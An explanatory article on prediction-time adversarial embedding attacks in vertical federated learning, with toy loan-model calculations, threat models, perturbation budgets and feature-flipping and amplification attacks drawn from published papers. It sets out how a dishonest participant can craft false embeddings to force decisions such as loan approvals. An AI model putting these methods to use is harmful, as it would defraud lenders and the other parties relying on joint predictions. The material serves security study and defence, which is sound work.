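# Adversarial embeddings at prediction time in vertical federated learning

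## How several agents make one prediction from separate features

In vertical federated learning, several organisations train and use one machine-learning model together. Each holds different information about the same people or objects, and none may give its records to the others. The method is called "vertical" because the data can be pictured as a table, with one row per person or object, whose columns are divided among the participants. *Vertical Federated Learning*, a survey by Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), reports that WeBank, a Chinese online bank, works with an invoice agency in this way to build risk models for its business customers. Each record stays divided after training, so the participants have to cooperate on every prediction, and a participant that sends false data can change the result.

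Vertical federated learning is usually illustrated with a bank and a financial-technology firm that jointly score a loan applicant. In *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the bank has its customers' savings and loan records, and the firm has information on the same customers' stocks and securities. The bank would judge loans better with both sets of data, but privacy law limits what the two companies may exchange.

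Each organisation that supplies features is an agent (papers also write client, party or participant). The server combines what the agents send and computes the prediction. It often belongs to the organisation that holds the labels, the right answers for past cases, such as which borrowers repaid. Here the bank holds the labels and acts as both the server and one of the agents. In other designs a neutral third party runs the server. Deployments tend to be small. In *ADI*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022) counted two participants in most real-world designs and never more than four.

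### One prediction, step by step

When somebody applies for a loan, the server sends the applicant's identifier to every agent. The agents have already worked out which customers they share, usually by private set intersection, a cryptographic procedure that finds the common entries of two lists without revealing the others. Agent $i$ looks up its own features $x_i$ for the applicant and runs them through its local model $f_i$, the bottom model:

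$$h_i = f_i(x_i)$$

The output $h_i$ is the embedding, a list of numbers that is usually shorter than the raw record. The agent sends the embedding and keeps the record. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that humans cannot interpret these numbers, so nobody at the bank can tell by looking at an embedding whether it describes a wealthy customer, or even the right customer.

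With $M$ agents, the server joins the $M$ embeddings and applies its own model $f_0$, the top model:

$$p = f_0([h_1, \dots, h_M])$$

The square brackets stand for concatenation, which means the server joins the embeddings end to end in one long vector. The output $p$ has one probability for each possible label, say 0.8 for "refuse" and 0.2 for "approve", and the label with the highest probability is the prediction. *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this protocol, and most work on attacks and defences uses a very similar one.

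Some systems add instead of concatenating. Liu and colleagues' survey separates systems whose top model is trainable, typically a neural network, from those in which the server only applies a fixed function to what it receives. Logistic regression shows why a fixed function can be enough. Its score is a weighted sum of all the features, and a weighted sum splits cleanly by agent:

$$w \cdot x = w_1 \cdot x_1 + w_2 \cdot x_2$$

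The bank computes one term, the financial-technology firm computes the other, and the server adds them and converts the total into a probability. Adding one point to either term raises the total by one point, whatever the other term is. If the server instead runs a neural network on concatenated embeddings, the effect of one agent's numbers may depend heavily on everyone else's.

Every agent has to answer every query because the top model takes an input of fixed length, with each agent's block in its place. According to Zhao and colleagues, removing a suspect participant typically means rebuilding the whole system. The agents also have little time to answer. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes credit-card fraud detection, where the issuing bank holds the labels and its own transaction data while a payment provider holds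 behavioural and device data on the same users. The bank pays the provider per query and must approve or decline each purchase within a strict time limit.

The agents can also be sensors instead of companies. *CoPur*, by Liu, Xie and colleagues, divides the sensors of a smartphone and a smartwatch into ten agents, including the phone's accelerometer, the watch's accelerometer, location and audio. A "fusion centre" then predicts whether the user is sitting. Here one owner controls all the devices and can protect them during training, whereas a bank cannot protect another firm's computers.

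Systems differ in whether the agents learn the outcome, and the literature disagrees about what is normal. In Yao and colleagues' protocol, the server broadcasts the full probabilities to all agents and accepts repeated queries about the same applicant, up to a limit, in case a transmission fails. In Pang and colleagues' system, both firms also receive the result. Qiu and colleagues defend the assumption that participants receive the probabilities because participants in consulting-like services need them for their own decisions, and because some schemes for paying participants use them to value each one's data.

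Zhao and colleagues argue that an attack relying on the top model's probabilities conflicts with the setting, because the parties that only supply features have no access to that model and may not even know what it predicts. Yet even the attacker they describe as realistic sends queries after deployment and observes the responses. The disagreement probably comes from assuming different contracts between the parties. For example, a lender that shares in the loan will learn the decision, but a fitness tracker maker that answers an insurer's queries may be told nothing.

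### Training

Training follows the same path forward and adds a return trip. For a batch of past applicants the agents send their embeddings, the server computes predictions, and the holder of the labels measures the error with a loss function $\ell$, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. The server adjusts the top model to reduce the loss. It then sends each agent the gradient $\partial \ell / \partial h_i$, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in each number of that agent's embedding. By the chain rule, the agent converts this into a gradient for the parameters $\theta_i$ of its own bottom model,

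$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_i} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_i} \cdot \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial \theta_i}$$

and takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The cycle repeats until the predictions stop improving. No agent has seen the others' features, and only the holder of the labels has seen the labels.

At prediction time the server sends no gradients back, so an agent that wants to know how its embedding affects the result has to find out another way. Many systems also encrypt the embeddings and gradients in transit or compute on them in encrypted form. This keeps the values secret but doesn't stop an agent from submitting a false embedding.

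### Why the defences of horizontal federated learning do not carry over

Google proposed federated learning in 2016 for a different arrangement, now called horizontal, in which every participant has the same columns for different rows. For example, millions of phones each hold their own user's typing history and together train a model that predicts the next word. The basic method is federated averaging, which *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) describes in detail. The server sends the current model to a random selection of agents, each agent improves its copy on its own data for a few steps, and the server averages the returned copies, giving more weight to agents with more data. When training ends, every agent receives the complete model and runs it alone. A malicious phone can therefore spoil the shared model during training but takes no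 part in other phones' predictions afterward, as Pang and colleagues point out.

In vertical learning, no agent has a complete model to run, except under methods that Bourgerie and colleagues group as training for isolated inference. In one such method, an agent trains a smaller model that imitates the joint one from the agent's features alone, so it needs no embeddings from others at prediction time.

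Horizontal learning also has a well-developed protection against bad participants during training, called robust averaging. A single machine that reports absurd values can move an ordinary average arbitrarily far. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses two replacements, the median and the trimmed mean, each applied separately to every coordinate of the reported gradients. The trimmed mean drops a fixed fraction of the values at each end and averages the rest. If five machines report 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50 for a coordinate, the mean is 10.8, the median is 1.0, and the trimmed mean without the top and bottom values is about 1.03.

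This works because all the honest machines are estimating the same thing. Each has a sample from one common distribution, so their gradients scatter around one true vector, and a value far from the crowd is probably wrong. Yin and colleagues can even say how much damage remains. With $m$ machines holding $n$ samples each, a fraction $\alpha$ of them malicious, the error of the trimmed-mean method is of order

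$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

for strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped ones with a single lowest point), leaving aside logarithmic factors and the number of parameters. They prove that, up to those factors, no algorithm can do better.

Different agents' embeddings do not estimate a common value. The third number in the bank's embedding and the third number in the financial-technology firm's come from different networks that read different data, so their median is meaningless, and the two embeddings may not even have the same length. *CoPur*, by Liu and colleagues, calls robust averaging inapplicable here because the agents show no apparent redundancy. *RVFR*, an earlier paper by Liu, Xie and colleagues from the same group, makes the same point. However, a customer's savings and securities are statistically dependent, so one agent's embedding carries some information about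 what another's should be, but the server has to learn that relation from data before it can use it.

### A three-agent loan model

A toy model small enough for mental arithmetic has the same structure. Three agents each send one number, the score is their sum, and the bank approves the loan if the score is above 0:

$$s = h_1 + h_2 + h_3, \qquad \text{approve if } s > 0$$

For one applicant, the honest embeddings are $(-1, -1, -1)$. All three agents hold mildly unfavourable information, so the score is $-3$ and the bank refuses the loan. In a real system, the embeddings are vectors, and a neural network often replaces the sum.

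Robust averaging would change the bank's decision on a second applicant. Agent 1 knows of a recent default and sends $-5$, while agents 2 and 3 know nothing bad and send $+1$ each. The score is again $-3$ and the bank again refuses. If the server instead took the median, or dropped the highest and lowest values, it would get $+1$ and approve. An outlier in horizontal learning is probably an error, but here it comes from the only agent with the relevant fact. The server cannot tell an honest $-5$ from a false one by the number alone.

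### Terms for describing attacks and measuring them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a trained model misclassify it. In the classic case, the attacker changes every pixel of an image by an amount too small to notice. In vertical federated learning, an agent controls only its own part of the input, so agent 3 in the toy model can choose only $h_3$.

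A norm measures the length of a vector, and the distance between two vectors is the norm of their difference. Two norms are common. The Euclidean norm $\|v\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the infinity norm $\|v\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of any entry. For example, the difference between $(-1,-1,-1)$ and $(0,0,0)$ is $(1,1,1)$, which has Euclidean norm about 1.73 and infinity norm 1. A limit on the infinity norm of a change caps the change to each entry separately, so changing all three entries by 1 is within the limit whenever changing one of them by 1 is. The norm ball of radius $\epsilon$ around a vector is the set of all vectors within distance $\epsilon$ of it.

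An attacker with white-box access knows the model and can calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to its own input. With black-box access, it can only submit inputs and observe outputs. An agent in a vertical system always knows its own bottom model, so the terms refer to what it knows about the rest of the system, chiefly the top model and the other agents' embeddings. The papers differ a good deal in the access they assume. *CoPur* uses a white-box attack in some of its tests but acknowledges that a real attacker may not easily obtain the gradients. The attacker in Yao and colleagues' paper has no access to the gradients, so it estimates them from repeated queries.

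Attack success rate is the share of attacked samples on which the attacker gets the outcome it wanted. If it wants the label $y_v$ on $s$ samples that the model had classified otherwise, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction for sample $i$ under attack, the rate is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{s} \sum_{i=1}^{s} \mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_v)$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Robust accuracy is the share of samples that the system classifies correctly while the attack is under way.

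The attack's success rate and the system's robust accuracy need not add up to 100%. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants, should refuse 50 of them, and decides every case correctly when there is no attack. An attacker targets the 50 refusals and turns 40 into approvals. The success rate is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and robust accuracy is 60 out of 100, because the 50 deserved approvals and the 10 remaining refusals are still correct. Robust accuracy also depends on the attack used to measure it. A defence that keeps 80% of predictions correct against one attack may keep far fewer correct against a better one, so a measured value is an upper limit on what the system would achieve against the best possible attacker.

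## What counts as an adversarial feature attack

In an adversarial feature attack, someone who controls one or more agents sends the server false embeddings at prediction time in order to change the prediction, and leaves the trained model as it is. The term appears in the abstract of *RVFR*, where Liu and colleagues offer a defence against such attacks. The same paper states the attack as an optimisation problem:

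$$\min_{h_{adv}} \; \ell\big(f_0(\{h_{adv}, h_{benign}\}),\, y^A\big)$$

The attacker controls at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the $M$ agents, so with ten agents and $\alpha = 0.3$ it controls up to three. Those agents send the embeddings $h_{adv}$, and all the others send honest embeddings $h_{benign}$. The top model $f_0$ and the loss $\ell$ play the same roles as in training, but $y^A$ is the label the attacker wants instead of the true one. The attacker can adjust only $h_{adv}$.

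In the three-agent loan model, suppose the attacker controls agent 3 and wants the prediction "approve". The honest agents send $-1$ each, so the score is $s = h_3 - 2$. When the wanted answer is yes, the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction is $\log(1 + e^{-s})$. Agent 3's honest embedding of $-1$ gives a loss of 3.05, an embedding of 3 gives 0.31, and an embedding of 10 gives 0.0003. The bank approves when $h_3$ exceeds 2, and larger values only make the model more confident. The loss keeps falling as $h_3$ grows, so the problem has no exact solution unless something limits the size of the embedding. The formula limits how many agents the attacker controls but not what they send, although many papers add a magnitude budget.

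*RVFR* describes a narrower attack than its formula allows. In the text, the malicious agents send false embeddings only "for the instances with backdoor trigger", meaning samples that carry a pattern planted during training. In the experiment, a photo carries the trigger if its last text feature equals 1, and the malicious agent computes false embeddings for these photos with a bottom model that it corrupted during training. *CoPur*, by Liu and colleagues, keeps the formula but drops the trigger, so any sample can be a target. It also assumes that nobody interfered with training. Pang and colleagues likewise attack models that all parties trained honestly.

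### False embeddings, missing embeddings, or both

*CoPur* has three threat models. In the first, all the compromised agents send false embeddings, which they choose jointly. In the second, they send nothing, and the attacker can choose only which agents to silence:

$$\min_{\Omega^c} \; \ell\big(f_0(h_\Omega),\, y^A\big) \quad \text{subject to } |\Omega^c| \le \alpha M$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of agents whose embeddings reach the server, $\Omega^c$ is the set of agents that send none, and $h_\Omega$ is the incomplete joint embedding. The third threat model combines the first two. Some compromised agents send adversarial embeddings and others send none, and the two groups together can contain at most $\alpha M$ agents.

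Silencing agents is a much weaker attack than sending false embeddings. An attacker who can compromise up to three of ten agents has 175 ways to silence some of them, but an unlimited choice of false embeddings. Silencing can also only remove evidence. Suppose the bank's server counts a missing embedding as 0. For the applicant with honest embeddings $(-1,-1,-1)$, silencing two agents raises the score from $-3$ to $-1$, and the bank still refuses the loan. The applicant with $(-5, 1, 1)$ gets the loan if agent 1 is silenced, because only agent 1 had data on the default.

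The experiments in *CoPur* had a similar result. On the phone and watch data, an undefended system had a robust accuracy of 40.4% when one agent sent false embeddings aimed at the wrong label, and 38.3% when the audio agent also sent nothing. Each figure has a reported spread of about 16 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Which outcome the attacker wants

Yao and colleagues define the attacker's goals by what the model would have predicted without the attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label, such as "lend", and attacks samples to which the model gave a different label. In an untargeted attack, the attacker picks a label to avoid, attacks samples that received it, and succeeds if the model gives them any other label.

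*CoPur* instead defines an untargeted attack as one that tries to push the prediction away from the correct label. The two definitions differ when the model's original prediction is wrong. If the bank would wrongly refuse a creditworthy applicant, an attacker who turns the refusal into an approval succeeds by Yao and colleagues' definition, even though the attack corrects the bank's error.

With only two labels, changing a sample's prediction always gives the other label, so the targeted and untargeted goals are the same for any single sample. With more labels, they can differ. One of *CoPur*'s datasets has photos with five labels (buildings, grass, animal, water and person), and the targeted attacker has to make the model predict "grass". Changing the prediction from "person" to "water" would meet the untargeted goal but not the targeted one.

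An untargeted attacker might not solve an optimisation problem. In one attack that *CoPur* tests, the malicious agent flips the sign of its honest embedding and enlarges it, without knowing the model, the label or any other agent's embedding. This is still an adversarial feature attack, so the minimisation formula is better read as a description of the best possible attacker than as a condition every attack must meet.

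### Who the attacker can be

The most studied attacker is a dishonest organisation. Qiu and colleagues imagine a participant that sells favourable loan decisions. *Query-Efficient Adversarial Attack Against Vertical Federated Graph Learning* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2024) describes e-commerce platforms that jointly predict the interests of shared customers. A dishonest platform supplies false data to make a competitor's recommendations worse.

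Such an organisation fully controls its own features, bottom model and embeddings. It cannot see the top model or the other agents' embeddings, but it may have kept the gradients it received during training. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research that recovered some of the private training labels from these gradients. Papers differ on what else the attacker has access to. Chen and colleagues let it receive probabilities from the server. *Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) allows it no predictions or labelled training data, only labelled images from another source.

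It is a poor assumption that the attacker controls only a small fraction of the agents when those agents are organisations. There are usually two participants, so one dishonest company is already half of them. Qiu and colleagues compare this to the Byzantine generals problem, a puzzle about reaching agreement when some participants lie. In its standard form, $n$ generals can agree despite $m$ traitors only if $n > 3m$, so tolerating one traitor takes at least four generals. When two companies contradict each other, the server has no third participant to check them against.

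The second possible attacker is somebody who breaks into a sensor that the server's operator owns, as in *CoPur*. The intruder can read that sensor's measurements and send the server anything while posing as the sensor. The sensors do not communicate with one another, so compromising one does not directly reveal the others' embeddings, but an intruder who controls several can coordinate them. Unlike a bank that deals with another company, the operator faces no privacy rule that keeps it from its own sensors' data. The sensors send embeddings largely to save bandwidth. The operator could in principle request raw readings occasionally, but a compromised sensor could falsify those too.

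Clean training is a more natural assumption for an operator's own sensors than for other companies, since *CoPur* assumes that a malicious company also attacks during training. The assumption is still reasonable for some organisations. The attacker in Huang and colleagues' paper behaves honestly during training because altering data over a long period leaves statistical traces, and a company that was honest during training can later have a corrupt employee.

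Yao and colleagues study an outsider who can read, replay and alter the messages between agents and the server on at most $C$ of the $M$ channels, so $\alpha = C/M$. The attacker sees the embeddings that pass through those channels and the predictions that come back, but has no raw features and does not know the top model or the embeddings on the other channels. Unlike a company, it can switch channels between rounds. It also needs a weakness in the channel's security, because standard authenticated encryption lets the server reject messages altered on the way. A company or sensor that holds the proper keys can send a false embedding without such a weakness.

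### Changing the record or changing the embedding

An agent can falsify its embedding in two ways. It can edit the applicant's record and run the edited record through its honest bottom model, or it can ignore the record and write the embedding itself. The server receives a list of numbers either way, and the formal definition covers both. Editing the record adds a constraint:

$$\min_{x'_a \in \mathcal{X}_a} \; \ell\big(f_0(\{f_a(x'_a), h_{benign}\}),\, y^A\big)$$

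Here $f_a$ is the attacker's bottom model and $\mathcal{X}_a$ is the set of records the attacker could plausibly submit. An attacker who writes embeddings directly can also submit any embedding produced by editing a record, so editing the record can never achieve a lower loss.

Suppose agent 3 in the loan model knows the share $r$ of bills the applicant paid on time, and its bottom model computes $h_3 = 4r - 3$. This applicant paid half of them on time, so the honest embedding is $-1$. A perfect payment record would give $+1$, but the total would then be $-1$ and the bank would still refuse the loan. If agent 3 sends $+2.5$ instead, the bank approves it, although no payment record can produce an embedding above $+1$.

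A server that knew the normal range of $h_3$ would notice that 2.5 is outside it. But real embeddings have many numbers, and checking each one separately can miss impossible combinations. If a bottom model outputs the share of bills paid on time and the share paid late, honest embeddings look like $(0.5, 0.5)$ or $(0.9, 0.1)$. In the embedding $(1, 1)$, both numbers are within their normal ranges, but nobody can pay every bill both on time and late. When the bottom model is a neural network, the set of possible embeddings has a far more complicated shape.

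The papers differ in which of the two methods they use. Pang and colleagues alter the attacker's raw inputs. One version of their attack, bounded mutation, keeps the change to each feature within that feature's variance in the attacker's normal data, so the edited record still looks realistic. Qiu and colleagues treat prepared features and prepared embeddings as equivalent because the attacker controls its bottom model's output. They search for embeddings because continuous numbers are easier to optimise than categorical raw features. Chen and colleagues don't write embeddings directly because, they argue, finding good ones takes too many queries to the server. Their attacker instead edits its data, for example by inventing friendships or browsing records, and the unaltered bottom model computes embeddings from it.

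The views of Qiu and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues are compatible. An attacker with plenty of feedback from the server benefits from being able to choose any embedding. Chen and colleagues allow only one query, and with so little feedback, using the bottom model to produce the false embedding at least keeps it close to the kind of input the server's model has seen. In Huang and colleagues' intermediate approach, the attacker adds the same precomputed change to every record it attacks and also alters the bottom model, while trying to keep the resulting embeddings close to the honest ones.

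The server cannot check an embedding against the underlying record, because the record stays with the agent. A trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose programs and data the machine's owner cannot tamper with, does not solve this by itself. Huang and colleagues observe that a dishonest agent can still load a false record and a false model into it, and the hardware will then produce a false embedding even though it runs correctly.

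A record can also contain real data about the wrong person. In Qiu and colleagues' replay attack, the agent stores the features of customers whom the model confidently places in the desired class, then submits them for someone else. These features would pass a check that the data are real.

### Cases at the boundary

A faulty sensor can send the server the same embedding an attacker would. A broken accelerometer that reports a huge value, or a disconnected one that reports nothing, changes the joint embedding and perhaps the prediction. Microphone data may also be missing because the phone's owner refused an app permission to record. None of these is an attack, since nobody chose the embedding for its effect. *CoPur* still counts damaged sensors among the causes of missing embeddings, which is sensible for a defence because a system that predicts correctly whatever a few agents send also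 withstands their faults. A system that withstands faults may still fail under attack, because a fault is unlikely to produce the most harmful embedding.

Whether random noise counts as an attack depends on why the agent sends it. An agent that sends random numbers to spoil the bank's predictions is carrying out an untargeted attack, though a poor one. If agent 3 picks a number uniformly at random between $-5$ and $5$, it exceeds 2 and secures the loan for this applicant 30% of the time. If it deliberately picks 3, it succeeds every time with this applicant. Pang and colleagues make the same comparison and conclude that random inputs only "muddle" the prediction, whereas an attacker who chooses the input can steer the prediction to a particular label.

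An agent that falsifies its raw data to change the prediction is an attacker, even if it runs its bottom model correctly. A customer who lies to an honest agent is not an attacker in this sense, because the agent still sends an honest embedding of the record it has. For example, an applicant who exaggerates their savings to the financial-technology firm may get the same undeserved loan, but this is ordinary fraud that the bank would face with or without federated learning.

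Agents that add noise for privacy are the hardest to tell apart from attackers. In *HFIA* (Dong and colleagues, 2025), honest agents add noise to their own embeddings to stop a thief from reconstructing their features. The agents compute this noise from gradients, as an attacker would, but aim it at a model that imitates the thief's. The noise cut the thief's score to about 60%, where guessing scores 50%, and lowered performance on the joint task by less than 5%. According to *Stealing Split Learning Bottom Models by Recovering Embedding Geometry*, the server itself can copy an agent's bottom model from the embeddings it receives, and some defences perturb the embeddings to prevent this.

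These agents perturb their honest embeddings without wanting to change the prediction, but it may change anyway. For example, if an applicant's score is $-0.05$, privacy noise of $+0.1$ gets them the loan. The agent's purpose distinguishes this from an attack, but the server cannot observe that purpose, and a dishonest agent could pass off a small perturbation as a privacy measure.

### Feature inference attacks

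A feature inference attack has a similar name but is a form of data theft. The attacker uses the model's predictions to deduce another participant's private features. "Inference" here means deduction, not prediction as it usually does in machine learning. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2021) address this problem in *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning*. The attacker can do this while sending only honest embeddings, and the bank's decisions stay correct.

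The loan model shows how a prediction can leak information. Suppose the server converts the score into a probability of approval, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, and tells agent 3 that $p$ is 4.7%. Agent 3 can reverse the formula:

$$s = \log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx -3$$

Agent 3 subtracts its own embedding, $-1$, and learns that the other two add up to $-2$. It has stolen information but has not yet carried out an adversarial feature attack. However, it now knows that if it repeats the query with any embedding above 2, the bank will approve the loan.

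## How the allowed size of the perturbation changes the attack

An attacker who alters a photo to fool an image classifier usually keeps the change small, for instance by moving each pixel at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Yousefi and Debroy (2026) note in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* that such perturbations are often imperceptible to the human eye. Someone who checks the altered photo of a cat still sees a cat and suspects nothing. A small change also keeps the correct answer the same. If the attacker repainted the photo until it showed a dog, "dog" would be the correct answer.

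An attacker in vertical federated learning has much less reason to keep a false embedding small. No person checks the embedding, and nobody at the bank could interpret it. The size of the change also doesn't affect the right answer, which depends on the applicant's finances and not on what agent 3 sends. If the honest embedding is $-1$ and agent 3 sends 1,000, the applicant is no more creditworthy, so an approval is still a mistake.

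The server's software can compare each embedding with earlier ones and reject or shrink any that are unusual. A limit on the perturbation's size is therefore mostly an assumption about how strict these checks are.

### The budgets that researchers assume

*CoPur* sets no limit on the size of the perturbation. Liu and colleagues reason that the server cannot inspect the agents' raw data, so a compromised agent can perturb its embedding by a very large amount. Their targeted attack is a variant of projected gradient descent, a standard method for making adversarial examples, without the projection step. In each round, the attacker moves its embedding a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. The omitted projection would replace any result outside a norm ball around the honest embedding with the nearest point inside the ball.

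In the three-agent loan model, agent 3's honest embedding is $-1$. With a ball of radius 1, the agent can send anything between $-2$ and 0. If a gradient step takes the embedding to 3, the projection brings it back to 0, the score is $-2$, and the bank refuses the loan. Without the projection, the embedding stays at 3 and the bank approves the loan.

Even this attack has a practical limit, because the attacker takes a fixed number of steps. It takes 30 steps on the phone and watch data, with a learning rate (the factor that turns a gradient into a step) of 0.5, and 50 steps on the photos, with a learning rate of 0.1. One malicious agent out of four, holding 500 of the text features, cut the robust accuracy of an undefended system to 4.5%.

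Qiu and colleagues also set no limit on the size of the perturbation. Their attacker searches the whole space of real-valued vectors, starting from an embedding of all zeros and stopping after 300 iterations.

Yao and colleagues limit the perturbation $\eta$ to a share $\beta$ of the honest embedding's range:

$$\|\eta\|_\infty \le \beta\,(ub - lb), \qquad 0 \le \beta \le 1$$

Here $ub$ and $lb$ are the largest and smallest numbers in the corrupted agents' honest embeddings for that sample. If the numbers in those embeddings range from 0 to 2 and $\beta$ is 0.3, the attacker can change each one by up to 0.6. The attacker can therefore make larger changes for an applicant whose embedding numbers are more widely spread.

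Yao and colleagues present $\beta$ as the budget of a simple magnitude-based anomaly detector. However, the server never receives the honest embedding, so it cannot measure the perturbation directly and can only check the embedding that arrives. A server that accepts any number between 0 and 2 would catch an attacker who raised a 2 to 2.6 but miss one who raised a 0 to 2, even though the second change covers the whole range and corresponds to $\beta = 1$.

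Huang and colleagues have their attacker pay for distance. They state the problem with a fixed limit on the distance between the honest embedding $h$ and the false one $\hat{h}$, but their algorithm minimises a weighted sum:

$$\lambda_1 \|\hat{h} - h\|_2 + \lambda_2 \, \ell_{mis}$$

The term $\ell_{mis}$ is small when the attacker's own copy of the top model gives the wrong answer. The attacker chooses the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, which set how much stealth it gives up for a more reliable attack. Pang and colleagues' bounded mutation instead limits the change to the raw record, which then determines the embedding.

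### How far a budget can move the score

A linear model shows exactly what a budget allows. Let $h_a$ be the honest embeddings of the agents that the attacker controls, $w_a$ the weights the server puts on them, and $r$ the contribution of all the honest agents:

$$s = w_a \cdot h_a + r$$

The attacker sends $h_a + \delta$ instead of $h_a$, so the new score is

$$s' = s + w_a \cdot \delta$$

The change in the score depends only on the attacker's weights and its perturbation. If the budget requires $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$, the largest change the attacker can make is

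$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} w_a \cdot \delta = \epsilon \, \|w_a\|_*$$

The quantity $\|w_a\|_*$, called the dual norm of $w_a$, depends on which norm the budget uses. Under an infinity-norm budget, the attacker does best by moving every number by the full $\epsilon$, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. The dual norm is then the sum of the absolute weights. Under a Euclidean budget, the best perturbation points in the same direction as $w_a$, and the dual norm is the Euclidean norm. For example, with $w_a = (3, -4)$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the attacker can move the score by up to 3.5 under the infinity norm and up to 2.5 under the Euclidean norm.

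The distance between the honest score and the decision threshold is the margin, which is $|s|$ when the threshold is 0. The attacker can turn a refusal into an approval only if

$$\epsilon \, \|w_a\|_* > |s|$$

One budget can therefore protect some applicants and leave others exposed in the same system.

The choice of norm matters more when the attacker controls several agents. Suppose it controls agents 2 and 3 in the loan model, where every weight is 1, and $\epsilon$ is 2. An infinity-norm budget lets it increase each embedding by 2, which raises the score of the applicant at $(-1,-1,-1)$ from $-3$ to 1. A Euclidean budget on the two changes together limits their sum to $2\sqrt{2}$, about 2.83, so the score stays just below zero and the bank refuses the loan.

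Long embeddings also help an attacker with an infinity-norm budget. Suppose every weight has absolute value 0.1 and the attacker may change each number in the embedding by up to 0.05. With 10 numbers it can move the score by 0.05, but with 1,000 it can move it by 5, because it can make every change push the score in the same direction. The contributions of an honest embedding usually cancel in part, so the attacker's change can be large compared with an ordinary score.

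Without a budget, an attacker with any non-zero weight can change the prediction. It can choose $\delta = t\,w_a$, which changes the score by $t\,\|w_a\|_2^2$, and make $t$ as large as necessary. If the weight on agent 3 were 0.001 and the margin were 3, agent 3 would have to raise its embedding by a little more than 3,000. An agent whose weights are all zero cannot change the score, but there is no reason for the server to query it.

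This guarantee does not extend to every neural network. Suppose the server uses agent 3 only as a source of warnings:

$$s = h_1 + h_2 - \max(0, -h_3)$$

The applicant at $(-1,-1,-1)$ still scores $-3$. If agent 3 sends a million as $h_3$, the warning disappears and the score rises to $-2$, but no value of $h_3$ can raise it further. An attacker with no limit on the size of the perturbation can still fail if the top model responds to the attacker's embedding in only one direction or stops responding beyond a certain size.

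### The feature-flipping attack

The attacker doesn't need to know any weights to exploit the lack of a budget. In the sign-flipping attack from *CoPur* mentioned earlier, which Liu and colleagues call feature-flipping, a malicious agent $i$ multiplies its honest embedding $l_i$ by $-A$, where $A$ is an amplification factor:

$$h_i = -A \cdot l_i$$

The attacker doesn't need training data, and several attackers can reverse the signs of their embeddings without communicating. In a linear model with no constant term, reversing the sign of the whole joint embedding reverses the sign of the score and therefore flips the label. The attacker controls only part of the joint embedding, so it uses $A$ to compensate for the rest.

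In the loan model, agent 3 sends $+A$ instead of $-1$ for the applicant at $(-1,-1,-1)$, so the score is $A - 2$. The bank still refuses the loan with $A = 1$ but approves it with $A = 3$. In general, if the attacker's agents contribute $s_a$ to the honest score and the others contribute $s_b$, the flip changes the score from $s_a + s_b$ to $s_b - A s_a$. An attacker that supplies more than half of the score can reverse the label with $A = 1$. A dishonest company in a two-party system could easily be in this position, and with $A = 1$ its embedding would have the same norm as the honest one.

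Flipping can also strengthen the decision the attacker wants to reverse. For the applicant at $(-5, 1, 1)$, agent 3 has mildly favourable information, so it sends $-A$. The score falls from $-3$ to $-4 - A$, and the bank refuses the loan with even more confidence. An agent can reverse a decision this way only if its own evidence supported that decision. If it didn't, a larger $A$ makes the failure worse. Flipping is acceptable for an attacker who wants to spoil many predictions, but it is a poor method for one who has been paid to get a particular applicant a loan.

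Liu and colleagues tested the attack on the phone and watch data with $A$ set to 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20. Three of the ten agents were malicious, and they reported the phone's state, its surroundings (such as light and air pressure) and the time of day. The robust accuracy of the existing defences dropped significantly as $A$ grew, even though the attacker did no optimisation and did not choose the three agents for their influence. *CoPur*'s defence did much better. A defence tested only at $A = 1$ could therefore look far stronger than it is.

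### Where extra size stops helping

Success does not keep rising with perturbation size in every attack. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker that behaves honestly during training but stores the embeddings it computes. Using as few as one labelled example per class, the attacker infers which stored embeddings belong to its target label and averages them. At prediction time, it multiplies the average by an amplification factor, adds a little random noise and sends the result. The paper calls this a "triggerless backdoor", but it is an adversarial feature attack because the attacker does not change the trained model.

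In a system with one attacker and three honest agents, raising the amplification factor increased the attack's success at first. Success then levelled off, mostly after the factor passed 3, the ratio of honest to malicious agents. The loan model also has its turning point at this ratio. It has two honest agents for each malicious one, and agent 3 wins against $(-1,-1,-1)$ when it sends more than 2. When all agents have similar influence, a lone attacker has to outweigh the others combined.

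Beyond about twice the ratio, the attack's success usually fell significantly. Liu, Lou and colleagues suggest that very large embeddings are easier for a defence to detect and can also produce wrong labels other than the target. A simple example with three labels reproduces the second effect. Suppose the honest agents give the correct label 4 points, the target label 1 point and a third label $-6$ points. Each unit of amplification of the attacker's embedding adds 0 points to the correct label, 2 to the target and 3 to the third label.

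| Amplification factor | Correct label | Target label | Third label | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | $-3$ | correct label |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 | target label |
| 6 | 4 | 13 | 12 | target label |
| 8 | 4 | 17 | 18 | third label |

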